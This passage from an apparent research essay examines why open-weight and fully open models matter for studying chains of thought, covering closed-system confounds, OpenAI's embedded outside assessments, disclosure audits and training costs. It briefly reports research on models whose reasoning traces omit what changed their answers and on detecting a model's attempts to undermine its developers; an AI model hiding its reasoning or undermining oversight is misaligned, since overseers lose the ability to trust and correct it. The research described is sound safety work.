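3. To explain a result by the language model, a researcher has to separate the model from the software around it. A closed system may add a hidden prompt, filters, web search or its own decoding rule, so nobody outside knows which part produced the result. This is the credit assignment problem.
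4. Many questions require next-token probabilities or activations, and closed systems provide limited probabilities at best. This is the information restriction problem.
5. Closed models in their present form therefore can't reliably support most work on evaluating models, comparing them or explaining their behavior.

The credit assignment problem is especially serious for chains of thought. If a closed system sends the apples problem to a calculator, it can answer 9 directly without the language model doing any arithmetic. If the system reasons in a hidden trace before giving what looks like a direct answer, the measured CoT gain will be much too small. An experimenter who runs downloaded weights knows that no other component took part and can see every token the model wrote.

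The premise about versioning is strong for product names such as ChatGPT but weaker for dated versions, which give researchers at least some time to check each other's results. Michaelov and colleagues reply that they know of no provider that both promises lasting access to old versions and gives users a way to trust that those versions haven't changed. They recommend reporting the version and date of each run. Readers can then tell when not to expect the same behavior, though this doesn't make a result repeatable.

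Michaelov and colleagues accept several exceptions, each of which avoids or narrows the first premise. A single case is enough to prove that something can happen. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed that a model can write a convincing explanation that omits what changed its answer, and this finding still holds even though the two models they tested are no longer available. A closed model can also produce a mathematical proof for others to check, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on what wrote it.

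The most important exception is research on deployed systems. Hundreds of millions of people use closed products, so a researcher who studies the effects of AI on users should generally test the products they use. For example, a study of whether a summary of the model's reasoning makes people more likely to trust a wrong answer should test the whole product, including its hidden prompt, filters and summaries. An isolated open-weight model would be more transparent but less relevant. Testing the whole product avoids the credit assignment problem, since the researcher makes no claim about the language model alone, but the versioning problem remains because the company may change the product next month.

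This reply is valid for claims about products, but not for claims about what happens inside the model. The table applies this distinction to some typical claims about chains of thought.

| Claim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A trace can omit what changed the answer | Yes | Yes |
| A product's summaries make users trust wrong answers | Yes, for that product at that time | Only if the product uses that model |
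| One model's traces are more faithful than another's | Only with fixed versions and full traces | Yes |
| The model used a written step to reach its answer | Only if the provider accepts edited traces | Yes |
| A certain part of the training data taught the model to check its work | No | No, this also needs the data |

The argument is probably too strict about general findings. Traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1 and the models that Young tested later also often leave out the influence of a hint, so confidence in this pattern doesn't depend on GPT-3.5 staying the same. A study of a closed model can start this research, and studies of open-weight models can then confirm the pattern and examine its cause. An exact figure, such as Claude's 25%, depends much more on the model version, the hints and the classifier.

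Open weights don't guarantee repeatable results either. Michaelov and colleagues suggest online hosting as a cheap way to avoid the versioning problem, but a host might compress the weights or change its software without saying so. They list both changes as causes of different results. Researchers who need to repeat a result exactly should keep their own copy of the weights and record the software and hardware they used.

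### Access for selected assessors

Some companies have started to give a few outside organizations more access than the public gets. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behavior or internals of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, the four organizations can use model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

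Parts of this work concern chains of thought. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test, among other claims, whether the reasoning behind a model's attempt to undermine its developers would be detectable. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to checkpoints and to the attempts the model wrote during training. Records of this kind showed how the use of "wait" changed in Olmo 3. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings.

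NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes access under the pilot as much more restricted than the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which employees they can interview. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things.

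The limits on publication matter most to other researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect what readers can judge.

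The public should still learn more from an assessment under these terms than from a company's own report. An assessor with checkpoints and training records can investigate causes that Turpin, Michael and colleagues could only guess at from outside. But other researchers can't rerun the analysis or try a different classifier on the same traces, so they have to rely on the assessor's judgment. If METR finds that reinforcement learning made OpenAI's traces less informative, the closest public test would be on Olmo 3's RL-Zero checkpoints, which come from a different model and a much smaller training run.

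## Why few developers release everything

As of December 2026, three developers have a current fully open reasoning model with at least 7 billion parameters: Ai2 (Olmo 3), the Institute of Foundation Models (K2-V2 and K2-Horizon) and the Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus 1.5). Hugging Face and AMD have each released a smaller one, and Marin offers only base and instruction-tuned models. Ettinger and colleagues presented Olmo 3 in November 2025 as the first fully open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters or more.

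Far more companies publish only the weights than release everything. The usual explanations are the law, cost, competition and safety, and some people add that full openness makes models worse. An explanation is convincing only if it accounts for the particular parts a company withholds.

### How much developers disclose

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documents for 41 model releases from 17 families, up to the end of August 2026. They checked each release against 24 requirements about pretraining, such as naming the largest public datasets in the training data or publishing the training code. ChatGPT made a first pass, and both researchers then checked every decision. The second researcher could see the first's decisions, so the audit doesn't show how often two people working separately would agree.

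The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 requirements on average, and none met more than 10. The other 14, which came with substantial training code and data, met 16.1 on average, and none met fewer than 14. Part of that gap comes from how the groups are defined, because publishing code and data meets some of the requirements and also puts a release in the second group.

Ten families had more than one release in the sample.

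| Family | Scores in order of release (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, from the first LLM to V4-Flash | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | 5, 5, 4 |
| Llama 1, 2 and 3.1 | 10, 6, 8 |
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Ministral 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 4 mini | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Qwen 1, 2, 2.5 and 3 | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| K2 and K2-V2 | 17, 15 |
| Marin 8B and 32B | 16, 16 |
| OLMo 1 to 3 | 15, 17, 17 |

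From one release to the next, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. This is weak evidence of a general decline, because if rises and falls were equally likely, 17 changes would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time. DeepSeek shows the clearest decline, with three falls in a row.

A developer can also get a higher total score while disclosing less about its data sources than it once did. Meta's report on Llama 1 named the data sources and gave the share of each. Its report on Llama 3.1 gives shares only for broad categories, but it scores higher than the Llama 2 report because Meta described its data processing better.

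A lost point doesn't prove that a developer hid something. Islam and Zaman counted an older document only if the newer release made clear that it still applied, so a company that changed nothing and didn't say so would lose points. The requirements are also strict. Olmo 3 lost its point for compute use, even though Ettinger and colleagues published the number of GPUs, the number of days and the cost. None of the 41 releases got the point for reporting overlap between training data and tests.

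For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a team led from Stanford scores companies out of 100 on how they build their models, what they disclose about them and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of the fall comes from a change in method, because the 2025 edition had new requirements and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Islam and Zaman note that this edition also found lasting gaps in disclosure about data and compute, the subjects that matter most for reconstructing a model's history.

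### Copyright and privacy

Developers who can legally train on a text often can't legally distribute copies of it, as the Open Source Initiative points out in defending its definition of open source AI.

However, this explains only why companies withhold data. None of the 27 open-weight releases in the audit met the requirement for access to training code, even though a company can usually publish code its own staff wrote. Only one disclosed its largest public datasets, although nobody needs permission to name a dataset. A company may fear that naming its sources would invite a lawsuit, but the law doesn't require it to keep them secret.

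The Apertus developers chose their data so that they could share it. Excluding restrictively licensed material and honoring opt-outs retroactively must have removed some text, but according to Xu and colleagues, Apertus 1.0 still trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-V3. The loss of quality could matter more than the loss of quantity, since a model may learn more reasoning per token from restrictively licensed textbooks than from ordinary web pages. Apertus is much weaker than Olmo at competition mathematics, but the two teams also trained their models differently, so the scores don't show how much the data rules hurt performance.

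Using only open sources doesn't fully protect privacy, because openly available pages also contain personal details. The Apertus team removed such details and trained the model in a way that discourages it from reciting text word for word. Keeping a dataset secret gives only partial protection. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered training examples, some with personal information, from a model's output (cited in Islam and Zaman). Publishing the dataset would still expose far more, so privacy is a good reason to withhold some documents, but a weak reason to refuse to describe them.

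Some newer training methods leave developers with no fixed dataset to publish. In December 2026 Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2, a model that operates a web browser. Mynavi News' *Ai2、ブラウザ操作AI「MolmoWeb 2」公開* (2026) reports that Ai2 published the weights, training data and code. But part of the training was reinforcement learning on live websites, and some of the pages will have changed by the time anyone repeats it.

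Ai2 avoided this with DR Tulu 2, a model that searches for information and writes reports. Training the previous version had cost about $5,000 in search fees, according to Gigazine's *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場* (2026). For the new one, Ai2 collected web pages in advance and built a simulated search engine from them. Because this environment is fixed, researchers can repeat an experiment without paying a search company or worrying that the web has changed.

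### The cost of training

Xu and colleagues write that fully open models are becoming rarer as development gets more complex and expensive. They may be right about the share of all releases, but the number of fully open reasoning models has gone up since 2025.

The cost is high. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 32B Olmo 3 Think model cost $2.75 million to train, which corresponds to about 1.4 million GPU hours at $2 each. That covers only the successful run, and a developer also has to pay for the experiments that lead up to it. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases these experiments take up 82% of a training effort. If that were true of Olmo 3 32B, the total would be about $15 million.

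*K2-Horizon* gives enough detail to estimate the computation for its six models. A common rule of thumb is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The table applies this to pretraining only.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Operations (× 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 | At most 5.9 | At most 1.13 |
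| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.03 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 3.8 | 21.9 | 0.50 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 6.9 | 21.9 | 0.91 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32.2 | 21.9 | 4.24 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 4.7 | 21.9 | 0.61 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 23.6 | 15.1 | 2.14 |

Training the six K2-Horizon models took about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, at least seven times as many as Olmo 3 32B. At Olmo's price per operation, that would cost roughly $20 million. This estimate is very rough because Olmo's $2.75 million also covers later training stages and the two teams used different hardware. The dense 32B model took about twice as much computation as the 375B mixture of experts, so the models that let researchers compare sizes on the same data were a large part of the expense.

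None of the three main fully open developers depends on selling access to its models. The K2 models come from a university in Abu Dhabi. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the work on Apertus, whose first version was trained on the center's Alps supercomputer. Ai2 relies mainly on funding from a foundation set up under the instructions of its late founder, Paul Allen. It also has a five-year, $152 million grant for open models, with $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia and the rest from the US National Science Foundation.

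Cost is therefore a well-supported explanation for why so few institutions train fully open models, but it doesn't explain why a company that has already trained a model keeps the data secret. The 21.6 TB of pretraining data for K2-Horizon would fit on one large hard drive. Cleaning up code, writing documentation and getting legal advice cost much less than training the model.

### Protecting a commercial lead

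A company that gives away weights that cost millions may still have reason to hide the list of websites it used, because the two help rivals in different ways. The weights are one finished model, which will be out of date within months, while a rival could use the data, the filters and the records of failed experiments to build the next model. If exploration can take up 82% of the effort, those records could save a rival more money than the weights would.

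Publishing weights can also help a company attract customers. Developers who build on a small free model may later pay for a larger closed one from the same company, and Alibaba now offers both kinds in its Qwen4 family. Releasing the training data as well would do little to attract these customers.

The evidence that developers withhold parts of their models to protect a competitive advantage is mostly circumstantial, but this explanation fits the pattern of releases quite well. The three main fully open developers don't sell access to models. Several companies that release a lot of training data also earn their money in other ways. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to people who train models, and Hugging Face runs a site where people share them. Competition would also explain secrecy about training code, which copyright and privacy can't easily explain. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in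 *Beyond the Binary*, accept that competitive advantage may be a legitimate reason to withhold parts of a model, provided that the developer says precisely what it has released.

Keeping training data secret probably protects companies less than they would like. Rivals can train on text that a downloaded model generates, as Ai2 did with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and so copy some of its abilities without seeing its data. When a company stops naming its data sources, it is hard to tell whether the reason is commercial or a fear of lawsuits. Either could explain why Meta did not name the sources of Llama 3.1's training data.

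### The risk of misuse

Özcan and colleagues are mainly concerned about the weights, because a developer can't recall them after publication and anyone can fine-tune them cheaply to remove safeguards. Licence terms that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues also warn that more capable models could help people create pathogens or carry out cyberattacks. They conclude that developers should publish the weights of advanced models only after showing that the risks are manageable.

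Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody wants to remove them. Ai2 taught MolmoWeb 2 to refuse harmful requests, such as posing as a human participant in an online chatroom. According to Mynavi News, this training raised the 27B model's refusal rate from 61.9% to 95.5%, and the rate stayed there after reinforcement learning on ordinary browsing tasks. But the 9B model's rate fell from 93.7% to 88.9% during the same kind of reinforcement learning. A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model for an innocent purpose could cause a similar drop without noticing.

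The risk of misuse gives developers of very capable models a serious reason to keep the weights closed. But for companies that have already published weights, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, publishing the training data as well would add much less risk. Someone who wants a model without safeguards can fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen for very little money, whereas training a comparable model from raw data would cost millions.

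The data could still help an attacker a little. Someone might search it for dangerous instructions that the developer failed to filter out, or study the refusal examples to find requests they don't cover. Others could use the same access to find and report dangerous documents, or to check a developer's claims about filtering. Safety may justify withholding particular documents, but it is a poor explanation for keeping the whole dataset and the training code secret after releasing the weights.

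### Does full openness make models worse?

Xu and colleagues say that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. Nathan Lambert, who had worked on Olmo's later training stages, wrote *Farewell Ai2* for Interconnects as he left Ai2 in June 2026. He described Olmo as far from the frontier even among models of similar size. He also thought that fully open methods for post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, were falling further behind.

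K2-Horizon doesn't fit this description so well. The K2 Team compared its 375B model with four open-weight models from about the same time: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling. The K2 model came first or second on most tests of coding and of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, higher than all four. It did worse on expert-level science. The team ran this comparison itself. Nemotron's developer also publishes much of the data for that model family.

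The smaller K2-Horizon models also have the gap in science. It might come from books and papers that a fully open developer can't republish, but it could equally come from differences in the amount of training or the choice of data. The comparison can't separate these causes.

For some kinds of data, openness need not be a handicap. The K2 Team, for example, could publish K2-Horizon's synthetic pretraining text because its own pipelines had produced it. But outside models generated most of K2-Horizon's fine-tuning data, so its results depend partly on companies that keep their data secret.

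Fully open models have usually been weaker than less open ones, but their developers have usually had less money as well, so the gap doesn't establish that openness itself lowers performance. To measure the effect of openness directly, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with only publishable data and once with all the data it could legally use.

### Will the fully open projects last?

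Ai2 matters more than its size suggests because most of the evidence about how reasoning develops during training comes from its models. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in early 2026 after two and a half years, partly to work on AI at the largest scale. Bill Hilf, the chair of its board, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He also said that work on Olmo would continue and that all programs planned for 2026 were fully funded.

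The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that Farhadi then joined Microsoft, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who had led Olmo. Unnamed people told GeekWire that Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing its general annual funding with grants for specific proposals, and that it would favor practical applications over building open models. The fund replied that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that it was still developing its wider strategy. The move to proposal-based grants is therefore fairly well reported, but what the fund will pay for after 2026 is less certain.

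Lambert's departure in June added to the doubts. He wrote that he hadn't got a large post-training project started since Olmo 3. That month, outsiders asked whether Ai2 would stop training Olmo from scratch, and an Ai2 employee disputed that it would. Ai2's interim chief executive, Peter Clark, had said in an interview Ai2 published in May that open models "remain fundamental to what we do" and that teams were working on the next generation.

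On 9 October, Ai2 (2026) announced that the next Olmo was in pretraining. It will be a mixture of experts that combines attention with recurrent layers, which carry forward a compact summary of earlier text. In an earlier experiment, a model with both kinds of layer matched Olmo 3 7B on MMLU after training on 49% fewer tokens, so the new design might make each training run cheaper. The new model will be less convenient for some interpretability work, because information from an early reasoning step can reach the answer through the recurrent layers as well as through attention.

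Ai2 then put out four releases in four days, starting on 30 November:

- **Olmicro:** the suite of small base models, which Ai2 presents as a modern successor to Pythia.
- **DR Tulu 2:** the research model trained with simulated searches.
- **MolmoWeb 2:** the model that operates a browser.
- **Molmo 3:** a model that judges distances and surfaces in images. ENTER.CO's *Molmo 3, la IA que supera a Gemini y GPT-6* reports that its weights, training data and code are all available.

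These releases show that Ai2 is still active and still publishes its data, but they aren't all open in the same way. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* calls the model fully open, but Gigazine reports that Ai2 built it from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. It is therefore an open-weight model with open data for its last stage of training, like OpenThinker3. If Ai2 stopped pretraining its own models, researchers could no longer use its newest ones to find out where reasoning first came from.

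Existing models would remain usable if the projects that made them ended. Anyone can keep a copy of Olmo 3 with its data and checkpoints, and Ai2 reports that Google has already repeated the pretraining of the 7B version with different software and chips. But models go out of date, as Pythia has for chain-of-thought research, so researchers need continued funding for new fully open models. That funding now comes mainly from a foundation and a government grant in the United States, a university in Abu Dhabi and public institutions in Switzerland.
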